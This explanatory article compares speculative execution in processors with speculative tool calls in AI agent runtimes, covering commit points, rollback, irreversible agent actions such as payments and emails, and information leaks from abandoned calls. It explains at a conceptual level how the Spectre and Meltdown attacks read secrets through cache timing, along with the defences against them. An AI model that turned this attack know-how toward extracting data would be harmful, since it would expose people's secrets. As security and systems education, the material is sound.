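# Speculative execution in processors and AI agents: rollback, leaks and irreversible actions

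## What does it mean to act before a decision is confirmed?

Speculative execution means doing work based on a prediction, before it is clear whether the result will be needed. Most modern high-performance processors work this way. A processor runs instructions that a program will probably reach, keeps the results if the program does reach them, and throws them away otherwise. In 2018 security researchers published a family of attacks called Spectre, which showed that the discarded work leaves traces an attacker can use to read secrets.

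Some AI agents now do something similar. An agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by using other software, which is often slow. To save time, some agents start a web search, a test run or a database query on a guess, before the model has requested it. If the guess is right, the result is ready when the model requests it, but if the guess is wrong, the system has to deal with unneeded work. This is harder for an agent than for a processor, because an agent's unneeded work may include a payment, an email or a deleted file, while a processor's unneeded results sit inside the chip.

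### What processors and agents wait for

A processor runs a program as a long sequence of small instructions, and it often reaches one that it can't yet complete, commonly because it is waiting for data from memory. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), a processor core finishes an operation in about one nanosecond, while a fetch from main memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, or roughly 200 clock cycles.

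Processors also speculate at branches, where a program continues in one of two ways depending on a condition. For example, a program might approve a purchase if the account covers the price and refuse it otherwise. If the account balance has to come from main memory, the processor can't tell which instructions come next until the balance arrives, which can take several hundred clock cycles, as Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) note in *Spectre Attacks*. Without speculation, Intel explains, the processor would have to let earlier instructions resolve before it ran later ones. With speculation, it picks the more likely direction and continues before the balance arrives.

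An agent waits for its model to write each step, and then for any outside software the model calls. These delays last seconds or minutes. Sui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Act While Thinking* that the outside software accounted for 35 to 61 percent of the time an agent took to answer a request.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. To let it do more, a developer gives it a list of tools, pieces of software that each have a name, a description and a set of inputs. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* includes examples such as fetching the weather, looking up a customer's account and issuing a refund for a lost order. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and fills in its inputs. For a question about the weather in Paris, the call names the weather tool and gives Paris as the location.

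The call is still only text. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own." A separate program reads the request, runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model then reads the longer conversation and writes either another tool call or a final answer.

That separate program is the runtime, which other authors call the harness or the executor. Liu, Kundu and Beerel (2026), in *Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents*, stress that it is distinct from both the model and the tools, and that it alone controls which calls and results enter the history that the model later reads. The runtime can therefore start a call that the model never requested and leave it out of that history.

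Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes an example in which a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. In the first turn, the model issues a call to run the tests, and three fail. In the second, it issues a call to read auth.ts and the matching test file. In the third, it edits the code and runs the tests again, and they pass. In the fourth, it writes a closing message without a tool call, which ends the loop.

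Each of those turns had to finish before the next could begin. But the second turn was easy to predict because the user had named the file, so a runtime could have opened it while the tests were still running.

### Predict, run early, then commit or discard

A speculative runtime acts on such guesses. It predicts the next tool call, often with a smaller and faster model, and issues it while the main model is still writing or an earlier tool is still running. A call issued this way, before the agent has decided to make it, is a speculative call. Once the main model makes its actual choice, the runtime compares it with the prediction. If they match, the runtime uses the result of the early call, which is finished or at least under way. If they differ, the guess was a misprediction, and the runtime discards the early result and runs the call the model chose. *Speculative Actions*, by Ye, Ahuja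 and colleagues, takes this scheme from processors and keeps their rule that early results are used only after a match.

A runtime has to predict both the tool and its inputs. It may correctly predict that the model will charge a card but get the amount wrong.

To commit a speculative result is to make it final and visible. In a processor, according to Intel's *Hardware Features and Behavior Related to Speculative Execution* (2026), instructions that ran on a correct prediction "retire", and their results join the official state that programs can see. The processor squashes instructions that ran on a wrong prediction, which Intel calls transient instructions. For agents, Liu and colleagues define a commit as the step in which the runtime adds executed calls and their results to the official history and advances the task's live state to match.

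Rollback restores the state that held before the speculative work began. A processor does this by reloading a saved checkpoint of its registers, the small stores that hold the values it is working on. An agent runtime that has tried out edits in a scratch copy of some files can delete the copy.

Both definitions assume that the system can hide early work until it has decided whether to keep it. This is true of a processor's registers but not of many tool calls. An email sent on a guess has reached its reader, whatever the runtime later records. *SPECMEM* (2026), which describes a system for speeding up tool calls, states that running a drafted call before the check is complete commits its side effect, even if the runtime then rejects the draft. Such a call takes effect at issue time, when it leaves the runtime, instead of waiting for the commit point, the moment from which an action is confirmed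 and may take lasting effect.

### Effects outside the system

An external effect is a change or disclosure outside the system that the agent's runtime controls. It is irreversible if no later action can fully undo it.

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents, when designing systems that recover from crashes, often by returning to an earlier saved state. In *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues distinguish these systems from an "outside world" that cannot roll back. A printer can't take back a character, and a cash machine can't recover the money it has handed to a customer. Before sending any output, the system must ensure it can recover the state from which it sends that output, whatever fails afterwards. They call this the output commit problem.

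A crash-recovery system can satisfy the condition by saving enough information before it dispenses the cash. The withdrawal is correct, so the only danger is that a crash will erase the record of it. A speculative agent cannot satisfy the condition by saving information, because whether the payment is wanted depends on a decision that the model or the user has yet to make.

### Speculation and parallelism

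Running several tool calls at once is not in itself speculation, because the model has already asked for every call in the batch. A model can ask for more than one tool in a single turn. OpenAI's guide has an example in which the model reports the weather in two cities and adds that it has sent an email. A runtime may run these calls at the same time or hold some back. Anthropic's agent software, for example, lets read-only tools run together but runs tools that modify anything in sequence, so that they don't conflict.

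In *Ghost Tool Calls*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) distinguish parallel calls, which all belong to a plan the agent has chosen, from speculative calls, which the agent may later drop. Two calls can leave the runtime in the same second and look identical in network traffic even if one is speculative.

The two techniques also save different stretches of time. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TomasuLLM*, approximate the duration of an agent's run as

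$$D = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \bigl( m_k + \max_{j} t_{k,j} \bigr)$$

Here $D$ is the duration of a run with $n$ turns, $m_k$ is the time the model spends on turn $k$, and $t_{k,j}$ is the time taken by the $j$-th call in the batch the model requests in that turn. The formula already accounts for parallelism within a batch, since the runtime waits only for the slowest call. The times of successive turns still add up, because the model can't write the next turn's calls before it has read the results of the current turn.

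Suppose a job has two turns, each with five seconds of model time followed by a 20-second tool call. The job takes 50 seconds. Running calls within a turn in parallel can't shorten it, because each turn has only one. But if the runtime guesses the second call and starts it alongside the first, both finish at second 25. The model then takes five seconds to request the second call, whose result is already available, so the job ends at second 30. This works only if the first call doesn't change anything the second one reads. If the guess is wrong, the job still takes 50 seconds, and the runtime has made an unnecessary call.

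Most turns contain a single tool call. Yu and colleagues report that fewer than 10 percent contained two or more. In the 212 long coding sessions they examined, the average run spent 9,315 seconds inside tools, and parallel calls saved 54 of those seconds.

### A trip to change

Suppose a user has a ticket for a Thursday flight to Lisbon, but their meeting has moved. They ask an assistant to get them a Friday flight, tell their colleague Dana the new arrival time, and clear away the old booking. The assistant might look up flights, hold a seat, charge a card for the fare difference, email Dana, and delete the old booking file.

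*Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists tools for a simulated airline agent, including ones that search for flights, update a reservation and cancel one. The airline scenario comes from *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test of customer-service agents, whose rules require the agent to list the details of any booking change and get an explicit yes from the user before making it. The user's yes is therefore the commit point, and changing the booking earlier would break the rule even if the agent had correctly guessed that the user would agree.

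Suppose the runtime predicts that the user will choose the first flight on Friday morning and acts on that prediction before the user chooses, but the user sees the options and picks the evening flight. Which of the five calls could the runtime safely have started?

Looking up flights seems harmless, since the morning results just go unused. The held seat is a little worse, because nobody else can buy it until the hold lapses or the runtime releases it, if the airline allows that. A wrong charge calls for a refund, which is a form of compensation, a later action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it. The card statement will show both entries, and the user may be short of money until the refund arrives. Dana has read that the flight lands in the morning, and the correcting email may reach her after she has rearranged her day. If the runtime deleted the booking file in a scratch copy,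 the original is untouched, but if it deleted the only copy on someone else's server, the user may have needed that file to claim money back on the Thursday ticket.

Ye and colleagues cite deleting records and placing orders as cases where naive speculation does harm, and would limit early execution to calls the system can reverse if the prediction is wrong. They count a refund or a replacement as a reversal, though a user left with two card entries might not agree.

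### What a wrong guess changes and what it reveals

The test so far has been how the world differs, after a wrong guess and any clean-up, from how it would be if the runtime had waited. The flight search easily passes this test, but it also sends the airline's server a route, a date and possibly a customer number, which the server may have logged. If the user now cancels the whole trip, the airline still knows that someone was thinking of flying to Lisbon on Friday.

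What a wrong guess reveals is therefore a separate question. Mohammadi and colleagues study it by comparing the record of every call the runtime issued with the record of those whose results or effects it went on to use. Calls that appear only in the first record include ghost calls, which are speculative calls that an outside party received and the agent then abandoned. A ghost call may have changed nothing the user cares about, and a rule that allows early execution only for read-only tools would permit it.

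An action can also change something without disclosing information. For example, deleting a file on the user's own computer may destroy something valuable but reveal nothing to outsiders. A runtime may be able to repair a change later, through rollback or a refund, but disclosure is complete as soon as the other party has the message. Any protection against disclosure therefore has to act before issue time.

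Processor designers had dealt only with the official state, which their chips restored after every wrong guess. Kocher and colleagues note that people had therefore assumed these errors had no security implications.

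## How does a processor run instructions early and undo the wrong ones?

A processor can safely run instructions early because it holds their results in temporary storage before making them official. It runs each instruction as soon as the inputs are ready, but makes the results official in the order the program lists the instructions. If a guess turns out to be wrong, the processor discards the results that depend on it before they become official.

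One example is the P6, which Intel sold as the Pentium Pro and described in a tour of its design (Intel, 1995). The main problem was slow memory. Over the previous ten years, processors had become ten times faster, while main memory had become only 60 percent faster. In the tour's example of four instructions, the first loads a number from memory, the second adds that number to another, and the last two do arithmetic on unrelated numbers. If the number isn't in a cache, a small, fast memory that keeps copies of data close to the processor core, an older processor stops until main memory supplies it. The P6 leaves the first two instructions waiting and runs the other two.

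### Fetching instructions and predicting branches

The P6 fetches instructions from a cache and splits them into simpler steps, which Intel calls micro-operations. It typically looks 20 to 30 instructions ahead of the program's current position. Intel estimated that those instructions include five branches on average, so the processor must predict where each branch leads before it can fetch the instructions after it.

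Intel's P6 processor predicts branches with a branch target buffer, a table of 512 entries that records where earlier branches led and whether they were taken. *Intel's P6 Uses Decoupled Superscalar Design* (Gwennap, 1995) reports that the P6 keeps four bits of history per branch, which lets it recognise repeating patterns such as taken, taken, not taken. If a branch isn't in the table and jumps backwards, the P6 assumes the program will take it, because backward jumps usually close a loop. That guess is right on every pass through the loop except the last.

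Intel put the accuracy of the table at more than 90 percent. But the instructions furthest ahead are useful only if the processor predicted every earlier branch correctly. If the five guesses were independent and each was 90 percent reliable, all five would be right only 59 percent of the time. At 95 percent, the figure would be 77 percent.

### Renaming registers

Programs reuse a small number of registers, so unrelated calculations often seem to depend on each other. The IBM System/360 Model 91, a 1960s mainframe, had four registers for floating-point numbers. Suppose a program loads a number into register F0, divides it and stores the quotient in memory. It then loads a different number into F0 and adds something to it. The addition doesn't need the quotient, but a processor that tracks only whether F0 is busy has to finish the slow division first.

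Tomasulo solved this problem for the Model 91 in *An Efficient Algorithm for Exploiting Multiple Arithmetic Units* (1967). Each register carries a tag that identifies the unit due to supply its next value. If an instruction needs a value that isn't ready, it takes the tag instead and waits in a reservation station, a small holding area in front of the arithmetic circuits. When a unit finishes, it broadcasts the result with its tag, and every register or station with a matching tag copies it.

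In the example, the second load gives F0 a new tag, so the quotient goes directly to the waiting store and never enters F0. The addition can therefore finish before the division. For a typical loop from a program that solves differential equations, Tomasulo calculated that the scheme cut each pass from 17 cycles to 11.

The P6 gives each result its own slot in a set of 40 and keeps a table of which slot holds the latest value of each register, a technique now known as register renaming. Up to 20 micro-operations can wait in its reservation station, and each runs once its inputs and a suitable circuit are available, regardless of program order.

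### Retiring instructions in program order

The Model 91 could also make results final out of program order, so when an instruction failed, later ones might already have taken effect. Smith and Pleszkun give an example in *Implementing Precise Interrupts in Pipelined Processors* (1988). In a loop, a floating-point addition takes six cycles. The next instruction, which adds one to the loop counter, takes two cycles and finishes first. If the floating-point addition then overflows, the program stops with the counter already increased.

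Smith and Pleszkun call an interrupt precise if every instruction before the saved position has finished and no instruction after it has changed anything. Precision matters in normal operation too, because a program may ask for data that isn't in main memory. The operating system then has to fetch the data and restart the program at the instruction that asked for it, which can go wrong if later instructions have already changed the registers.

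Their paper proposed the reorder buffer, a queue in which each instruction reserves an entry in program order. Results can arrive in any order, but the processor checks only the oldest entry. If that instruction has finished without an error, the processor retires it by copying its result into the official registers, then moves to the next entry. If the instruction has failed, the processor stops there and prevents later instructions from changing the registers.

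The paper also described the opposite approach, a history buffer. The processor saves the old register values before writing results directly into the registers, and after a failure it restores the old values, newest first. Smith and Pleszkun simulated both approaches on a Cray-1S supercomputer. Forcing instructions to finish in order reduced performance by at least 16 percent. The slowdown was as little as 3 percent with the history buffer, and also with a reorder buffer that let later instructions use results before they were written to the registers.

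A processor recovers from a wrong branch prediction the same way it recovers from a failed instruction, according to the lecture notes for the University of Crete's *CS425 Computer Systems Architecture*. It goes back to the point where things went wrong and restarts from there. Hardware built to handle errors could therefore also undo wrong predictions.

### One branch, two outcomes

In the earlier example, a program checks an account balance before approving a purchase, which here costs €50. If the program approves the purchase, it adds €50 to the day's sales total and writes the new total to memory. Otherwise, it prepares a refusal. The processor predicts approval because most recent purchases were approved.

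While the balance is coming from main memory, the processor fetches the approval instructions and places them behind the branch in the reorder buffer. The addition doesn't need the balance, so it runs immediately, and the new total waits in the buffer. The balance then arrives and is €80. The processor compares the branch's actual direction with the predicted one, and they match. The load, the comparison and the branch retire, followed by the addition and the write. The approval instructions that were already complete add no delay.

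The next customer has only €30. The processor again predicts approval and computes a new total, but when the balance arrives, the branch goes to refusal instead. The processor discards everything after the branch, including the new total, the pending write and any approval instructions it had fetched but not yet run. It then starts fetching the refusal instructions. The load, the comparison and the branch were needed, so they retire as usual.

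The official registers never received the wrong total, so they still hold the right values. Designs that use checkpoints reload the saved registers instead. Either way, the program continues as if the approval instructions had never run, although data those instructions brought into the caches may remain there.

A misprediction also delays execution. The P6 determines a branch's direction only in the tenth of its 12 pipeline stages, and Gwennap puts the penalty for a wrong guess at 11 cycles or more, typically 15. Even so, Kocher and colleagues say that performance after a wrong guess is comparable to waiting until the branch's direction is known.

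As an illustration with invented numbers, take 1,000 branches, each of which would make the processor wait 20 cycles. Without prediction, the waiting adds up to 20,000 cycles. Now suppose that the processor predicts 95 percent of the branches correctly, that a correct prediction costs nothing, and that a wrong one costs the full 20 cycles. The total is then

$$1{,}000 \times (1 - 0.95) \times 20 = 1{,}000 \text{ cycles}$$

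At 90 percent accuracy, the total would be 2,000 cycles, so the last few percentage points make a large difference. The P6 designers gave their prediction table twice as many entries as the earlier Pentium's.

### The store buffer

A processor can easily discard a result while it sits in the reorder buffer. Undoing a store, an instruction that writes to memory, is harder because the write replaces the old contents. Another processor core might also read the new contents before the first core detects the error. Intel says of the P6, "Stores are never performed speculatively, there being no transparent way to undo them."

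The processor can still do most of a store's work early. The P6 splits a store into two micro-operations, one for the address and one for the data, and both can run while an earlier branch is still undecided. Their results go into the store buffer, a short queue between the core and the cache, where the write waits. If the store was on a wrongly predicted path, the processor drops the entry, and memory never changes. If the store retires, its write can proceed after all older writes. O'Reilly's *Store-to-Load Forwarding* describes the same arrangement in the later Pentium 4, which has 24 store buffers and doesn't let a write reach the cache or main memory until its instruction retires.

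Retirement is therefore the commit point, after which a wrong guess can no longer cancel the write. The write may reach the cache many cycles later, and other cores see the old value until then.

The delay mustn't change what the program computes. If a program writes a value and then reads the same address, memory may still hold the old value, so the processor supplies the new one from the store buffer. Intel's *Memory Ordering On Dynamic Execution (Pentium® Pro Family) Processors* (1997) guarantees this result, even though reads may otherwise go ahead of waiting writes. Instructions on a predicted path can therefore use a value that no other core can see and that may never reach memory.

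Holding writes back slows a program only slightly, because the program can usually continue without waiting for a write to finish. Delaying reads slows it more, because it often needs the value before it can continue. Early in the P6 project, Intel found that keeping stores in order had only a small effect on performance, while stopping loads from overtaking other loads or stores had a significant one.

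Performance depends on where the stores wait. In Smith and Pleszkun's simulations, the best designs lost 3 percent of performance if stores waited in the memory pipeline, but 12 percent if a waiting store held up the instructions behind it. A store buffer can also fill up. The Pentium Pro's holds up to 12 writes. A store waiting for data missing from the cache can block the store buffer and eventually stall the processor (Cebrian, Jahre and Ros, 2024, *Temporarily Unauthorized Stores*).

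### Reads and writes to devices

Some addresses refer to a device, such as a network card, instead of memory. A write to such an address may send the device a command, and the store buffer can hold that write back like any other. But a read may also have an effect. Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2019) gives the example of a FIFO, a queue that moves on to the next item each time the processor reads it. If the processor read the queue on a wrong guess and threw away the result, that item would be lost, and the program would later receive the next item instead.

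Chip designers therefore treat these addresses differently. Arm lets the processor read Normal memory early, but the processor may not access Device memory until the program actually executes the instruction that asks for the data. RISC-V's *Machine-Level ISA, Version 1.13*, the specification of an open processor design, requires processors to avoid speculative or redundant accesses wherever a read or write might have a side effect.

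Intel also forbids speculative accesses to one type of memory, "strong uncacheable", which suits devices. According to its manual, using this type for ordinary memory greatly reduces performance, so it isn't practical to apply the rule to all memory. Intel's processors have separate input and output instructions for devices. On the Pentium Pro, an input or output instruction waits until all earlier instructions have completed and the store buffer has emptied, and later instructions can't start running until it finishes.

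Arm's Device label prevents speculative access to data, but the processor might still read from the same addresses to fetch instructions. To prevent that too, software has to mark the region as non-executable.

The rules also depend on correct labels. Arm processors read the labels from the translation tables, which software sets up to map a program's addresses to physical ones. RISC-V's designers objected that this can cause system errors if software mislabels any entry. They put the labels in a separate hardware checker, which examines every access to physical memory.

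Processors therefore had a commit point for writes long before Spectre. Thirty years before the attacks, Smith and Pleszkun described how to hold stores back, and in 1995 Intel announced the P6, which had a rule against speculative stores. Ordinary reads had no such protection. In 1997 Intel warned programmers that the processor might carry out reads at arbitrary times, and that even a lock, which coordinates access to shared data, couldn't stop data from entering a cache early. The usual justification, given in Arm's guide, is that reading ordinary memory returns the data and has no direct side effects.

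## Why did rollback fail to protect secrets in Spectre?

When a processor reads ordinary memory, it keeps a copy of the data in a cache, and rollback leaves that copy in place. The copy doesn't change the results of the program that made the read, but another program may be able to detect it because cached data comes back faster. Spectre attacks use this timing difference to learn values that the processor read on a wrong guess and then discarded.

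### Caches and timing

A modern Intel processor typically has three levels of cache. Each core has two of its own, and all cores share the third. The processor copies memory into the caches in fixed-size blocks called lines, usually of 64 or 128 bytes, and a new line often displaces an older one.

A read from the nearest cache takes a few clock cycles, compared with hundreds for main memory. A program can't inspect a cache's contents directly, but it can time its own reads. If two programs share a cache, one can sometimes use those times to work out what the other has been reading. This makes the cache a side channel, an unintended trace from which someone can infer information.

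Side channels are much older than Spectre. *On the Spectre and Meltdown Processor Security Vulnerabilities* (Hill, Masters and colleagues, 2019) describes a 1970s attack on an operating system called TENEX. The system checked passwords letter by letter and stopped at the first mismatch. Attackers found a way to tell how far the check had got, so they could guess one letter at a time. For a password of eight letters, that cuts the maximum number of guesses from about 209 billion to 208.

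Researchers had also used cache timing to recover encryption keys, by observing which memory the encryption code read. Careful programmers responded by writing code whose memory accesses don't depend on the key. But as Kocher and colleagues point out, those precautions didn't cover instructions that a processor ran only because it had guessed wrong.

### What rollback restores

Computer architects divide a processor's state into two parts. The architectural state is what a program can read directly, mainly registers and memory. The microarchitectural state is everything else the chip keeps to run quickly, such as cache contents and branch predictor history. *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2018) explains that programmers can observe the microarchitectural state only indirectly.

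Rollback restores only the architectural state. Any cache lines that the transient instructions loaded stay in the cache. A leftover line changes how long a later read takes, but it can't make the program compute a wrong answer, because the cached copy has the same value as the memory it stands for. *Technical Perspective*, a commentary on the Spectre paper, likewise explains that the processor doesn't need to restore caches because they are invisible to the instruction set, the specification that software relies on.

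A later Intel manual contains a passage similar to the company's 1997 warning about data entering a cache early. Horn (2018), a researcher at Google's Project Zero who discovered Spectre independently of Kocher's group, quotes the later passage.

In the earlier purchase example, the processor wrongly predicts approval for a customer with €30 and reads the day's sales total. The program then refuses the purchase, and the total stays the same, but the line containing it may now be in the cache. Someone who detected that line would learn that the processor had recently read the total, but not its value. To reveal the value, a transient instruction would have to read from an address that depends on it.

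### The bounds-check example

Kocher and colleagues illustrate the attack with a bounds check, which keeps a program from reading past the end of a list. Suppose a program has a list of 20 items and returns the item at any position a user requests. If the user requests position 5,000, the program must refuse, because that position is outside the list, in memory that might hold a password or PIN.

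An attacker first requests valid positions, so the branch predictor records that the check usually passes. The attacker then requests the forbidden position. If the length of the list isn't in a cache, the processor has to fetch it from main memory before it can complete the check. While it waits, it predicts that the check will pass and runs the instructions that follow.

Those instructions make two reads. The first fetches the forbidden value, in this example one digit of a PIN. The second uses the digit to choose an entry in another table. If the digit is 7, the processor reads entry 7 and brings its line into the cache.

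The length of the list then arrives, the check fails, and the processor discards both reads. The program refuses the request. No official register contains the digit, and memory hasn't changed. But entry 7 is still in the cache, so an attacker who can tell which entry comes back fastest learns the digit. The attacker can repeat this for other positions to read the program's memory piece by piece.

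Horn compares two fragments of code. One only makes an out-of-bounds read, and rollback makes it harmless. The other also makes a second read, at an address that depends on the result of the first. This second read leaks part of the secret, because the secret determines which cache line it loads, and that line stays in the cache after rollback.

Canella and colleagues describe the transient instructions as the sending end of a covert channel, which is a side channel where the attacker controls both the sender and the receiver. The receiving end is ordinary code that runs later and retires normally. By then the processor has already corrected its wrong prediction, so it keeps the receiving code's results.

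The attacker's program tricks the victim program into reading memory that the attacker is not allowed to read. Security researchers call a program tricked in this way a "confused deputy", and *An Analysis of Speculative Type Confusion Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2021) applies the term to Spectre. Because the victim uses its own permissions, the attack can reach only data that the victim is allowed to read. If the victim is the kernel, the core of the operating system, that typically includes all of the machine's physical memory.

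The victim also has to contain suitable code. When Horn's team published its findings, it had not found an exploitable instance of the two-read pattern in any existing program. For its demonstration against the Linux kernel, it used eBPF, a feature that lets ordinary users supply small programs for the kernel to run.

### Conditional and indirect branches

The bounds check is a conditional branch, which can go in only two directions. In Spectre variant 1, an attacker makes the processor mispredict the direction. The processor then runs the code that the programmer put after the check, but with an input that the check should have stopped.

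Spectre variant 2 uses indirect branches, which take their destination from a register or memory. A drawing program, for example, might look up the address of the routine for the current shape and jump to it. If the address is slow to arrive, the processor predicts a destination from earlier jumps.

Programs that run on the same core can share the predictor that makes this guess. According to Hill and colleagues, many processors also told branches apart by only part of their addresses, so a jump in one program could influence the prediction for a jump in another. An attacker could use this to make the victim speculatively run a fragment of code that it would never have run at that point. The fragment reads a secret and leaves a trace in the cache before the processor detects the wrong destination and rolls back.

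Variant 2 works even if the victim has no vulnerable bounds check. The attacker still needs a useful fragment in code that the victim may execute, but most programs load several megabytes of shared library code where the attacker can look for one. In tests with a purpose-built victim, Kocher and colleagues redirected the chosen jump 99.7 percent of the time on one Intel processor and 98.6 percent on another. The effect disappeared when the attacking program ran on a different core.

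### How Meltdown differs

Meltdown, a related attack announced at the same time, does not depend on a wrong prediction. A program tries to read kernel memory, which the processor forbids. The read causes a fault, an error that stops the program's normal sequence. On vulnerable processors, later instructions could use the forbidden value before the processor dealt with the fault. The processor then discarded their results but left their traces in the cache, as in Spectre.

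Canella and colleagues distinguish Spectre from Meltdown by the kind of barrier that fails. Spectre gets around rules written in software, such as a bounds check, and the victim reads only data that it has permission to read. Meltdown gets around a rule that the hardware is supposed to enforce. They regard Spectre as a side effect of useful optimisations, but Meltdown as a failure of the processor to enforce its own protection boundaries. A processor can block Meltdown by giving later instructions a dummy value in place of the forbidden one, but that wouldn't help against Spectre, because the hardware allows the victim's read.

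In *Meltdown*, Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018) read kernel memory at up to 503 kilobytes per second on an Intel processor, with 0.02 percent of the bytes wrong. They also recovered passwords saved in Firefox. The attack failed on the AMD and Arm processors they tried, although those chips did run instructions past an illegal access. Lipp and colleagues suspected that a faster version might succeed. Kocher and colleagues later listed some Arm processors as vulnerable, and Canella and colleagues found a different Meltdown-type attack that worked on AMD.

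### The 2018 demonstrations

Horn's team reported the problem to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017, and the findings became public in January 2018. The first version of the paper by Kocher and colleagues described attacks in native code (programs compiled for the processor) and in JavaScript, which websites run in a visitor's browser. A later version, which Horn co-wrote, added attacks on the Linux kernel and on a machine that hosts virtual machines.

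| Target | Branch type | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| Test program, native code | Conditional | About 10,000 bytes per second |
| Chrome browser, from JavaScript | Conditional | None given |
| Linux kernel, through eBPF | Conditional | 2,000 to 5,000 bytes per second |
| Test program on Windows | Indirect | 41 bytes per second |
| Host machine, from inside a virtual machine | Indirect | 1,809 bytes per second |

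These rates all come from Intel processors of the Haswell generation. Kocher and colleagues also observed the vulnerability on four other Intel generations (Ivy Bridge, Broadwell, Skylake and Kaby Lake), on AMD's Ryzen, and on Arm-based phone processors from Samsung and Qualcomm. On one Haswell chip, the attack still worked with 188 simple instructions between the check and the forbidden read. That chip's reorder buffer holds 192 micro-operations, so the processor could run almost a full buffer of instructions before it detected the mistake. The P6 typically looked only 20 to 30 instructions ahead.

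Even these low speeds are enough to steal small secrets such as encryption keys. At 10,000 bytes per second, copying a gigabyte would take more than a day, but a 32-byte key would take about three milliseconds. At 41 bytes per second, the key would still take less than a second. Finding the key in memory could take much longer, and the attack from inside a virtual machine needed 10 to 30 minutes of preparation. Hill and colleagues give a rate of 500 kilobytes per second for variant 1, but this is 50 times the highest figure in the Spectre paper and suspiciously close to the rate for Meltdown.

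The native-code and Windows attacks were proofs of concept against programs that the researchers had written themselves. They showed that the processors leaked, but not how easily an attacker could steal data from an arbitrary program. The Linux attack, however, targeted an unmodified kernel. The JavaScript attack read private memory from the browser process in which it ran. This was worrying because Kocher and colleagues considered the main risk to be an attacker who can run code on the victim's processor, and a website does that whenever someone opens a page with JavaScript.

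The results apply to machines as they were before the repairs that began in 2018, so they don't measure what an attacker could read from an updated computer today.

### A correct processor that leaked

In January 2018 Intel stated that the attacks could gather data from devices that were "operating as designed". Its later white paper added that a susceptible processor was not necessarily working outside its intended functional specification. Intel had an obvious interest in saying so, but for Spectre the claim is correct. Hill and colleagues explain that since IBM's System/360 in 1964, the industry has defined a correct processor by the results it produces, regardless of timing. A processor that leaks through Spectre still produces the results this definition requires.

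Programmers treated a bounds check as a barrier that no instruction could pass until the check had succeeded, but the instruction set guaranteed only that the final results would be the same as if the instructions had run in order. This difference usually seemed unimportant because programmers assumed that nobody could see what happened in between.

Meltdown is harder to excuse than Spectre, because the processor passed a forbidden value to later instructions even though it had detected, or was about to detect, that the program had no right to it. Rollback worked here too, in that the value never reached an official register. Hill and colleagues trace this design to the mistaken belief that speculation is a "black box" that an attacker's code can't observe. In a separate article, Hill calls both Meltdown and Spectre design flaws and concludes that the existing definition of an instruction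 set is inadequate to protect information.

In both attacks, the processor kept discarded results separate from committed ones, as designed, but the secret escaped through state that the designers hadn't counted as part of the result. Having rollback restore the cache too would not be enough to stop this. *SoK* (2021), a survey of software defences against Spectre, notes that cache changes can leak during speculation, before rollback begins. Kocher and colleagues add that a transient instruction can affect timing in other ways, for example by keeping an arithmetic circuit busy when another instruction needs it. They conclude that almost any observable effect of speculative work could reveal a secret, and that hardware and software designers need a common understanding of what information a processor may expose.

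## How were processors repaired, and what remains exposed?

Chip makers could repair Meltdown in the processor because the processor failed to enforce its own rule. According to *SoK*, they can fix most flaws of that kind efficiently with new designs or with microcode updates, which change the control code inside an existing chip. Spectre is harder to repair because it exploits ordinary branch prediction. Defences against it stop speculation at risky points, keep secrets out of speculation's reach, remove the traces it leaves, or prevent attackers from steering it. None stops every attack, and researchers were still breaking deployed defences in 2026.

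### Stopping speculation at risky points

A fence is an instruction that makes the processor finish all earlier instructions before it starts any later ones. In the bounds-check example, a fence straight after the check would hold back both reads until the check had shown that position 5,000 was outside the list. Intel recommends fences at such points, but each one makes the processor wait as it would without branch prediction.

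*SoK* describes fences at every load or branch as secure but "prohibitively slow". Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Restricting Control Flow During Speculative Execution with Venkman*, measured the slowdown. Their system, built for an IBM POWER8 machine, adds fences throughout a program and arranges the code so that a mispredicted jump can't skip them. Programs took 3.47 times as long on average, and their code nearly doubled in size. Rearranging the code without adding fences made programs only 9 percent slower, so the fences caused most of the delay.

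A compiler can instead add fences only where the code looks dangerous. Microsoft's compiler, one of the first to do so, searched for known patterns and missed other code with similar vulnerabilities.

Index masking lets the processor speculate but forces the requested position into a safe range. In the example, an extra calculation might turn position 5,000 into position 0 before the first read, so even a wrong guess could fetch only the first item in the list. A broader technique, speculative load hardening, protects every array access. *SoK* describes it as safe against variant 1 but needlessly slow, because many accesses don't need protection. Shen and colleagues also tried confining reads to a permitted region of memory instead of using fences, which made programs take 1.68 times as long.

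A fence or a mask doesn't help if the processor jumps past it, which can happen when it mispredicts an indirect branch. A retpoline prevents this by replacing the indirect branch with a return instruction, after setting the return's predicted destination to harmless code. The processor then speculatively runs only that code until the real destination arrives. CyberInsider, a security news site, reports that a retpoline-based repair proposed in 2025 reduced performance by up to 8.3 percent in some benchmarks. However, Trujillo and Yan recount in *TONTOU* that an attack called Retbleed defeated retpolines on Intel and AMD processors.

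### Keeping secrets out of reach

Another approach is to keep secrets out of a program's memory, because the program may still read any of that memory on a wrong guess. Operating systems already give each process, or running program, its own memory. Google's Chrome browser adopted this separation, called process isolation, as its main defence against Spectre. With site isolation, Chrome runs pages from different websites in different processes, so a malicious page that reads all of its process's memory should find no data from the user's bank site.

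Process isolation protects code that nobody has checked for dangerous patterns. Its main drawback is higher memory use, since every process needs its own copy of some data. Messages between processes are also slower than reads within one.

Isolation is less useful where one program has to handle everyone's data, as the kernel does, because an attack on the kernel can still reach another process's secrets. Canella and colleagues also showed that Spectre attacks can cross process boundaries directly, and *SoK* calls Chrome's approach unsound for that reason.

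### Removing the trace

Hardware designers have proposed ways to let the processor speculate without leaving a usable trace. In the PIN example, a processor could delay the second read, whose address depends on the secret digit, until the bounds check finishes. Or it could let the read go ahead but keep entry 7 in a private buffer, and move it to the cache only if the instruction retires. The store buffer already handles writes in much the same way.

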